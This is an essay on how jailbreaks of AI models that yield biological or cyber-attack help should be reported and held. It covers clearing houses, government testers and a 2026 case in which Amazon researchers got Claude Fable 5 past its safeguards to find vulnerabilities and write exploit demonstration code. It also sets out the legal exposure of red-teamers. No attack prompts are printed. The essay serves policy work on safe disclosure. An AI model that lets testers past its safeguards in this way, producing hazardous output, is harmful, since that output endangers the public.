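The clearing house would hold the most material. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that, besides receiving reports, it could host shared collections of jailbreaks for developers to train classifiers on. Anyone who broke in would get working attacks on several companies' models. The clearing house would also depend on the companies it grades for some of its funding. Neither problem rules out a clearing house, but it would need to be unusually secure and independent, and nobody has yet said who would run it.

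Splitting the material would reduce the risk. The clearing house could keep the prompts, which developers need, and send the answers to a biosecurity organisation, which would grade them, report the grade and then delete them. A thief who got into the clearing house would find only the prompts, which, unlike correct answers, would become less useful as developers blocked them. However, a tester who disputed her grade would have to do so before the answers were deleted.

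Meserole would rather strengthen the existing channels, because building on trusted relationships is faster than starting new institutions. He directs the Forum, so he has an obvious interest in that view. He is probably right about speed, but the existing channels exclude independent researchers, whom Barton-Cooper and Gleave are trying to help.

### What government testers tell the public

Government institutes could also hold dangerous findings, and they already handle some. When red-teamers at the UK's AISI break a model's safeguards, the developer can learn the method while the public learns only the outcome. AISI did not need to publish any prompts or answers when it announced in December 2025 that it had bypassed every system it had tested, and how long that took.

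People believe AISI partly because it doesn't sell a product or compete for bounties. This is a reason to let a government institute confirm other people's findings as well as its own. The institute could read the tester's evidence in private and announce that a bypass existed and how long it took to find.

Still, this style of reporting leaves out a good deal. A statement about every system doesn't help a customer choose between two of them, and the time it takes to find a jailbreak doesn't show how long the developer took to fix it. AISI tests models from several companies, so it is well placed to notice when a jailbreak for one company's model also works on another's, but its public figures don't show whether it then warns the other companies.

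In the United States, the equivalent body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. According to Meserole, many developers have voluntary channels to the government, including to CAISI, and companies need to know when information they volunteer to an agency might become public. For most security reports, public release is a commercial concern. If an agency held a working biological jailbreak, a records request could also create a safety risk.

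### How Amazon's report shut down Claude Fable 5

The report with the largest consequences so far came from a company and concerned cyber security. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and had heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

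Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported on 18 June. Up to this point, the process was ordinary coordinated disclosure.

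Accounts differ on how the finding reached the White House. Fortune reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on Thursday 11 June during a call with officials that had been scheduled for another purpose. Axios reports that Amazon called officials that night to share its report, and that at least five other companies had called by Friday morning. Both accounts could be true if Jassy mentioned the finding and his staff followed up. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security and that it does not discuss the details. The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for what followed. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, mentions reports that officials were also worried about unauthorised Chinese access.

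On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Axios' source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat that it did not explain. At about 5.30 p.m. Anthropic received a letter that placed the models under export controls. These barred all foreign nationals from using them, including citizens of allied countries and people living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

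### The argument over severity

Anthropic maintained that the finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic names as tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it believes that Amazon's technique got past the classifiers only for requests within that margin.

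Katie Moussouris, who read the report at Anthropic's request, agreed. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". In the interview that Willison quotes, she described the result as the model working as intended.

The government's side put more weight on Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident, and that none of this would have happened if it had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. An official added that other models did not count as threats because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. This doesn't fully answer Anthropic's point, because if weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the report was not evidence that anyone had accessed Mythos's special abilities. But officials could reasonably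 have feared that a method that got past the safety margin would lead to one that went further.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence, though the company ran it on its own behalf while its main product was off the market. Its account also seems to have changed. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, the company maintained that its safeguards stopped the researchers from getting working exploit code, but in its 30 June statement it acknowledged the one demonstration. The earlier report may have garbled Anthropic's position, or the company may have learned more in the meantime. Officials had no agreed scale or neutral grader, so they had to choose between a worried investor and a developer defending its product.

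### The return of Fable 5

Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon over the next two weeks, and trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It admits that the classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, but the public heard this assessment from Anthropic itself.

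On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after what CyberScoop describes as an agreement with the Commerce Department. Fable 5 returned the next day. The suspension had lasted 18 days.

Anthropic announced several changes at the same time. It opened the HackerOne channel for cyber jailbreaks, began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common severity scale, and started to set up a team to watch for reports around the clock. It promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards so officials could test both before release. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. Fortune (2026) saw this as an attempt to settle national security concerns early and avoid another delay.

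### What carries over to biology

Anthropic's main argument, that other models could do the same, would be less reassuring in biology than in cyber security, where finding bugs is everyday work for defenders. If eight models all answered questions about making a pathogen more dangerous, that might show that Fable 5 added little risk, but several other developers would also need an urgent warning. The comparison would also be harder to run, because every model tested would produce more hazardous text.

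The choice of remedy would matter too. Export controls are aimed at foreigners, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans could have kept using a model that their government considered a threat. That might make some sense if the worry is a foreign intelligence service, but a novice who wants to make a biological weapon could live anywhere. An order against one company also does nothing about a jailbreak that works on its competitors' models as well.

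A 90-minute deadline leaves a developer little choice but to switch the model off, because that is too short to train and test a classifier. For biology, there may be a less drastic option. Fable 5 already routes some sensitive requests to a weaker model, and a developer could prepare to do the same with every biology question for a few days, without affecting other users. This would inconvenience biologists and would help only if the weaker model had less knowledge of biology, but it would be much easier to order at short notice than a complete shutdown.

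The episode may also have changed what companies are willing to tell each other. One person described the controls to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Developers now know that reporting a flaw in a rival's model to Washington can take that model off the market within about a day, and that a rival could do the same to them. The Forum warned in its May paper that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to regulatory duties, and the risk of losing a flagship product is a stronger deterrent than those duties. But developers that watched this happen also have good reason to take the next report seriously as soon as it arrives.

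Biological findings still have no clear route to other developers or governments. The new HackerOne channel is for cyber jailbreaks, and the clearing house that a presidential order of 2 June set up within the US government deals with cyber security vulnerabilities. Anthropic's promise to notify officials of significant jailbreaks is not limited to cyber security in its wording, so it ought to cover biology, but the company has not defined "significant" or set a deadline. The same announcement contains no promise to tell other developers, so the White House could learn of a jailbreak that worked on both Claude and Gemini before Google did.

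## The law on testing models and on holding dangerous biological information

A tester who wants to warn other developers or a government may already face legal risk, both for getting a model to answer forbidden questions and for keeping its answers. The developer can remove most of the first risk by giving her permission to test the model. It has much less power over the second, because the laws on weapons and terrorism exist to protect the public and a company can't waive them. No court appears to have applied any of these laws to a biological jailbreak, so how they would apply is partly guesswork.

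### Terms of service and account bans

The most likely penalty for testing a model without permission is a closed account. Terms of service often prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and Longpre and Appel warn that a broad reading of such clauses can deter people from looking for flaws. A script that sends one prompt fifty times to see how often it works might violate both prohibitions.

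*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose flaws. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers have lost accounts at many companies, and that some may worry about being hired there later. A banned tester may also lose the chat history that contains the evidence for her finding, and she can no longer check whether a fix works.

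Breaking the terms is normally a breach of contract, not a crime. The company could sue, but it would usually have to show a loss to recover much, and one person typing prompts causes very little loss.

### Hacking laws in the United States and Britain

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read "exceeding authorised access" narrowly. A police sergeant had searched a police database in return for money. The Court held that his improper reason did not make the search a crime under the Act, because he was entitled to use the database.

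A tester with an ordinary account is in a similar position, because she is allowed to use the model but has used it for a forbidden purpose. A prosecutor could argue that the classifier is a barrier and that she bypassed it. This argument is untested, but it seems weaker because a classifier screens requests and does not control who may use the system.

A tester faces greater legal risk after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company acted without authorisation when it kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop. A banned tester who opens a new account under another name risks the same finding, even if her original jailbreak was lawful.

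In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, or merely for breaking a website's terms. Under its definition, which HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* follows closely, good-faith researchers access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must also try to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer.

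It is unclear how well this fits AI. A jailbreak defeats a protective control, so it looks more like a security flaw than a biased or rude answer does. But a prosecutor might doubt that a researcher who asked for far more pathogen instructions than she needed was trying to avoid harm. Dark Reading's *Library of Congress Offers AI Legal Guidance to Researchers* quotes the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which concluded that good-faith AI research still had no clear legal safe harbour.

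The policy also binds only federal prosecutors, and the department can withdraw it. States have their own hacking laws, and companies can sue under the federal Act if they lose at least $5,000 in a year. They might reach that sum quickly if a court counted staff time spent on an investigation.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to gain access to a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. The Act defines authorisation by the kind of access a person has consent for. This may make it easier than under *Van Buren* to argue that permission to use a chatbot does not cover jailbreaking it, but that argument is also untested.

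Security researchers have long complained that the British Act gives them no defence for work in the public interest. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a statutory defence for people who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards. If Parliament limits the defence to flaws in computer security, people who test AI models will have to argue that a jailbreak counts as such a flaw.

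### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) makes it unlawful to circumvent a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. An AI product contains copyrighted software, so a company might claim that its safeguards are such a measure. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from this ban, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office.

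In the 2024 round, researchers petitioned for an exemption for work on the trustworthiness of AI systems. HackerOne, academics and the Hacking Policy Council, which promotes legal protection for security research, supported the petition, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Office must consult, also supported it.

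Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, recommended against the exemption. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports her view that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their online platforms, and that legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with them. Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* explains that an exemption would therefore not have helped. An official, Suzy Wilson, told reporters that the decision was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

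The refusal partly helped testers. Dark Reading reports that the ruling treated several techniques as outside section 1201, including prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model reads), bypassing rate limits, and registering again after a ban. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law welcomed this clarification in *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*, but warned that other techniques might still violate section 1201 and that hacking laws still applied. Testers who register again after a ban may therefore face legal risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, even if they don't violate section 1201.

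The test for an exemption makes this outcome hard to avoid. Under the Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024), petitioners must show that the ban on circumvention is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses over the next three years, so researchers who show that their methods never violate the ban also show that they don't need an exemption.

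The next round is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) announces ten classes of new, expanded or disputed exemptions, with supporters' evidence due by 7 December 2026 and opponents' by 22 February 2027. It gives the title of only one class, on repairing computer programs, so it doesn't show whether anyone has again requested an exemption for AI researchers. The Register intends to recommend renewing the existing exemption for good-faith security research on computer programs. New and renewed exemptions would last from October 2027 to October 2030.

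### What a safe harbour can promise

Since the law is unclear, researchers have asked companies to promise not to use it against them. In 2024, Longpre and his co-authors proposed two voluntary promises. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. The technical promise may matter more from day to day, because a company can close an account in seconds without going to court.

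HackerOne (2026) launched standard wording for AI research in January. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. The company also agrees to support a researcher if someone else makes a claim over authorised work. A researcher charged with unauthorised access can answer directly that the company authorised the work.

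The safe-harbour wording covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A tester who tries her prompt on three companies' models to see whether it transfers needs a safe harbour from each company. Adopting the wording also does not change a programme's scope, so a company could promise not to sue over a jailbreak and still refuse to pay for it.

HackerOne also recommends that protection apply by default, that the company not be the sole judge of good faith, and that it never withdraw protection afterwards. The last point is important in biology, where a tester and a developer may disagree about publication months after the test.

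Anthropic's May 2026 rules for its security bounty offer less than this. Anthropic promises not to take legal action if, "in our sole determination", a researcher made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. The researcher must also comply with every applicable law. The rules also exclude jailbreaks. GitHub, which hosts software code, gives more protection to people who test its own products. It treats research that follows its policy as authorised under the hacking laws and the DMCA, waives any DMCA claim over circumvention, and promises not to report accidental or good-faith violations to the police.

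Piao and colleagues found that 67 per cent of company policies that mention AI include a safe harbour clause, which gives testers some protection, compared with 18 per cent of those that don't mention AI. But most of the few policies that mentioned jailbreaks excluded them, so the clause often won't protect people who test for jailbreaks.

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give enough independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also agree not to retaliate against those evaluators for testing the models or publishing their findings, whether by legal action or by technical means such as closing accounts.

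The conditions for evaluators prohibit deliberately disrupting the service, misusing people's data, using their access in ways that seriously endanger the public, and using findings as threats. Evaluators must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but that procedure can't let the company delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. The company can ask for longer in exceptional cases, for example if disclosure would materially increase the risk.

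OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, yet the public summaries of their biological NDAs mention no such limit. This may not be inconsistent, because both companies could argue that bounty hunters are not the independent evaluators the code describes, or that publishing a biological jailbreak is the exceptional case it allows for. The second argument is much stronger for withholding a working prompt than for withholding the fact that one existed. Nobody seems to have tested either argument with the EU's AI Office, which supervises these companies.

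No company can promise that prosecutors won't bring charges or that another company won't sue. But a participant accepted by OpenAI or Anthropic has permission to attack the model, so she faces little remaining risk under the hacking laws as long as she stays within the rules. The rest of her legal risk comes from the model's answers.

### US weapons law and the text of an answer

Section 175 of the US criminal code makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to develop, make, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon. It is a separate offence to possess a type or quantity of agent that can't be justified by a peaceful purpose such as research. Both offences concern physical things. The code defines a biological agent as a microorganism or infectious substance, or a component of one, so a tester who has only a screenshot of instructions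 does not possess a biological agent.

Section 175 also covers attempts, conspiracies and helping a foreign state or organisation to acquire biological weapons, and a prosecutor could still use a folder of instructions as evidence of what someone was planning. A tester's emails to the developer and signed programme agreement are good evidence against that accusation.

Section 842(p), which Congress passed in 1999, is the law that deals with information directly. It forbids people to teach how to make or use a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about making or using one, if they intend the information to be used for a federal crime of violence. It also forbids them to teach or give this information to a particular person who they know intends to use it for such a crime. The law covers weapons involving a biological agent or toxin. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

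Because of these conditions, a tester who sends dangerous answers to a developer's security team does not commit this offence. Even someone who recklessly posts them on a public forum to embarrass the developer probably doesn't, unless she intends readers to commit violence. Free speech law is one reason Congress wrote the offence so narrowly.

The United States also has no general law that makes biological information secret. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is a private citizen with no access to government files. A model's answer about a nuclear weapon could therefore raise a legal question that an equally dangerous answer about a virus would not. Some bounties have covered both chemical and biological questions, but the same rules might not apply if a developer added nuclear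 ones.

### When an email is an export

Export controls, which the US government used against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, can apply to information as well as goods. The Export Administration Regulations restrict technology for developing or producing listed items, including many pathogens and toxins. Exporting technology includes sending it abroad and releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. Permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

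Under US export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. If a tester in Boston emails dangerous answers to a developer in San Francisco, and a French engineer on a work visa opens them, the tester may have exported any controlled technology in the answers to France. The tester may need a licence, depending on the content and the country. The rules cover only information specifically needed to develop or produce a listed item, so a vague or general answer would not qualify.

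The regulations do not cover published information, meaning information the public can get without restrictions on passing it on, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. A tester can rely on this exclusion if a model has only repeated a textbook. The exclusion is harder to apply if the model has combined forty papers into a procedure that none of them contains, because the combination may not count as published even though each fact in it is public. No court or published ruling appears to have settled this question.

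The exclusion also has the perverse effect of favouring the less responsible way to share an answer. A tester who posts it on an open website has published it, which takes it outside these export regulations, while one who sends it privately to a foreign engineer may need a licence. Posting can still be unlawful under other rules. Separate arms regulations cover some biological agents developed for military use and have a narrower exclusion for public information, and other rules forbid Americans to support foreign biological weapons programmes.

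A second exclusion covers fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It applies only if the researchers have not accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons. A university biologist who tests models independently might qualify. If she signs a bounty NDA that covers her findings, she probably doesn't qualify, and it could be harder for her to share them lawfully with a foreign colleague.

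Intent matters less under the US export rules than under the weapons laws. A person commits a crime only by breaking the export rules wilfully, but the government can impose civil penalties for an honest mistake. Export control is therefore the US law that a careful, well-meaning tester is most likely to break by accident. There is no sign that the government has pursued anyone over a bounty report, and it would have little reason to punish someone for telling an American company about a flaw in its own model.

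Developers can reduce the risk more easily than testers can, because they know who will read the report. A developer can send such reports only to staff allowed to receive them and get licences for other staff. Under the regulations, sending or storing technology with end-to-end encryption is generally not an export if the encryption is strong enough and the data doesn't go to certain countries. But this exception no longer applies once a foreign recipient decrypts the file.

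### Section 58 in Britain

British law is much stricter about possession. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. In 2019 Parliament added viewing such material online to the offence and raised the maximum sentence to 15 years.

In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords held that the prosecution must prove the defendant knew he had the material and knew what kind of information it contained, but need not prove a terrorist purpose. The defendant was a prisoner who had collected information about explosives, by his own account to annoy the prison staff, and the judges held that this could not be a reasonable excuse. The offence covers only information that by its nature calls for an explanation, so it doesn't cover a train timetable, even though a bomber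 might use one.

Detailed instructions for a biological weapon clearly call for an explanation, but a jailbroken model's answer may do so only if it is good enough. The researcher who reviewed NBC News's answers doubted that they would work as a complete set. No court seems to have decided whether such text is still of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist.

A tester in Britain would therefore depend on the defence of reasonable excuse. Parliament has named academic research and journalism as examples, along with cases where the person didn't know, and had no reason to believe, that the record contained this sort of information. The list is not exhaustive, so a bounty hunter who is neither an academic nor a journalist could still point to the developer's written permission, the fixed question set and her prompt report. Once she has produced enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution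 must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

The defence has to cover the whole time she keeps the material. Her reason for keeping it may be good when she reports the jailbreak but poor a year later, if the developer has settled her payment and she still has the answers. Rules on deletion would protect her from this risk and the public from a leak. If a programme instead told her to keep her copies until a dispute was over, that instruction would be useful evidence in her favour.

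Sending the answers may be a separate offence under section 54 of the same Act, which forbids instruction in making or using biological weapons, including making instructions available to the public. A person has a defence if she acted wholly for a purpose other than assisting terrorism. This defence should easily protect someone who reports the answers confidentially to a developer. It might also protect someone who published them to expose a company, but she would depend on a jury believing that this was her purpose.

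These laws apply to a tester in Britain even if an American developer has approved everything she did under US law. Neither company's public programme summary explains this. The application form could easily include a short warning telling participants to check their own country's law on possessing such material.

### Why permission doesn't waive a crime

A developer's permission can defeat a hacking charge because hacking laws protect the developer's computers, and an owner can decide who uses them. But the developer can't consent on the public's behalf to someone spreading weapon instructions. Under the weapons and terrorism laws, permission helps a researcher only as evidence of why they had the material.

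Evidence of a good purpose may not help at all when the material is child sexual abuse material. Longpre and colleagues describe this as strict liability, where even possessing an image as proof of a flaw, or submitting it in a report, may be illegal. Strictly speaking, US federal law does require the person to know what she has, but it has no general exception for research. It has a narrow defence for someone with fewer than three images, who must promptly destroy them or report them to the police.

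A tester who gets a model to produce such an image could therefore commit a crime by saving her evidence, even if the company had invited her to look for the flaw. This is why FLARE-AI rejects reports that involve such material, whether real or synthetic. Google's vulnerability programme sends researchers to a separate channel for illegal content. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a better reporting form leaves hard questions about researchers' liability unanswered.

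To deal with this, the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill in November 2025. It would let authorised testers, including AI developers and child-protection organisations, check whether models can produce these images. Ministers evidently thought a company's agreement would not be enough.

The contrast suggests that FLARE-AI's rule would be too strict for biology. A developer usually needs to see at least some of a dangerous biological answer to judge the jailbreak, and in the United States a tester can generally send it lawfully if she does so privately and for a legitimate reason. Britain might still benefit from a law like the one for abuse images. It could name approved biological testing as a reasonable excuse, so that testers would know they had one before any prosecution.

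### Can an NDA stop her from telling a government?

If a developer dismisses a researcher's report, she may want to warn an official. The biological bounties' NDAs appear to cover everything she found, and the companies' public summaries mention no exception for governments. A contract can't excuse her from answering a valid subpoena, so she can give evidence if investigators order her to, but her legal position is less certain if she volunteers it.

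US courts often refuse to enforce a contract that would stop someone from reporting a crime. But a developer whose model answers dangerous questions may not have broken any law, and its only fault may be fixing the flaw slowly. A judge would have to decide whether the public interest in hearing about a legal but dangerous flaw outweighs the tester's freely made promise to keep it confidential. No court seems to have decided that question in a reported case about an AI bounty.

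Several statutes limit what confidentiality agreements can do, but each was designed for somebody else.

| Law | Whom it protects | What she could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| US securities rule 21F-17 | Any individual | Possible breaches of securities law, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) | Any individual | Trade secrets, in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law |
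| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Employees of the largest AI developers who work on serious safety risks | Specific and substantial dangers to the public from a catastrophic risk, and breaches of the law |
| EU Whistleblower Directive (2019) | People who learn of a breach through work, including contractors, volunteers and the self-employed | Breaches of listed EU laws, now including the AI Act |
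| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers, including some contractors | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, and dangers to health or safety |

The securities rule protects the widest range of people. It forbids anyone to impede a person in contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce an NDA, and the SEC has used it against private companies as well as listed ones. But it would help a tester only if the jailbreak was relevant to investors. For example, if a developer had told investors that nobody had ever found a universal jailbreak in its model, a tester who had found one could probably report that to the SEC, but the rule wouldn't protect her if she sent the same report to health officials.

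The trade secrets law has a similar gap, because it prevents the company from suing her for revealing a trade secret only if she is reporting a suspected breach of law. It also might not defeat a separate claim that she broke her contract.

### Testers who are not employees

SB 53 is the law closest in subject to a bounty participant's situation, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with biological weapons. It bars developers from making contracts that stop covered employees from reporting such dangers to the state attorney general or a federal authority. It does not protect bounty participants, because they are not employees.

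The same law gives any member of the public a way to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. For biological risks, however, an incident generally requires that harm has already happened. A jailbreak that a bounty tester finds and nobody has misused doesn't appear to qualify.

The EU directive looks more promising. It covers self-employed people who learn of a breach through their work, and they can't sign away their rights under it. A professional who earns part of her living from bounties can reasonably argue that she qualifies, though the argument is weaker for a hobbyist who applied once. Either would also need to be reporting a breach of the AI Act or another listed law, and to have had reasonable grounds to believe her report was true. Whether a poorly handled jailbreak report breaches the AI Act is untested.

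British whistleblowing law protects disclosures about dangers to health and safety even where nobody has broken the law, and it voids contract terms that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. These rules would suit reports of biological jailbreaks well. But a worker must personally do work for someone under a contract, and an unpaid applicant looking for a flaw on her own schedule may not qualify. No British tribunal seems to have considered the question.

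In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that would protect independent contractors as well as employees who report AI security vulnerabilities or dangers to public safety. As introduced, it would also stop companies from using agreements to remove those protections. To be covered, a bounty participant would have to persuade a court that she was a contractor.

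Even if a tester qualifies under one of these whistleblower laws, the remedies may not help her much, because the laws mostly deal with dismissal, demotion and lost pay. A developer that wanted to punish her would more likely withhold her bounty, close her account, refuse her next application or threaten to sue over the NDA. The EU directive can protect against some of this, since it covers cancelled contracts and gives a defence against lawsuits, but the narrower employment laws mostly can't.

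A researcher's legal protection can also depend on which official she tells. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, have the expertise to understand a biological jailbreak, but neither is a regulator with power to penalise a developer. A law that protects reports to a regulator or the police may therefore not cover a report to either body. She might have less protection when she reports to an agency that could test her finding the same week than when she reports to one that can do little with it. The exception for governments that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want in the NDAs would remove much of this uncertainty if it named both bodies.
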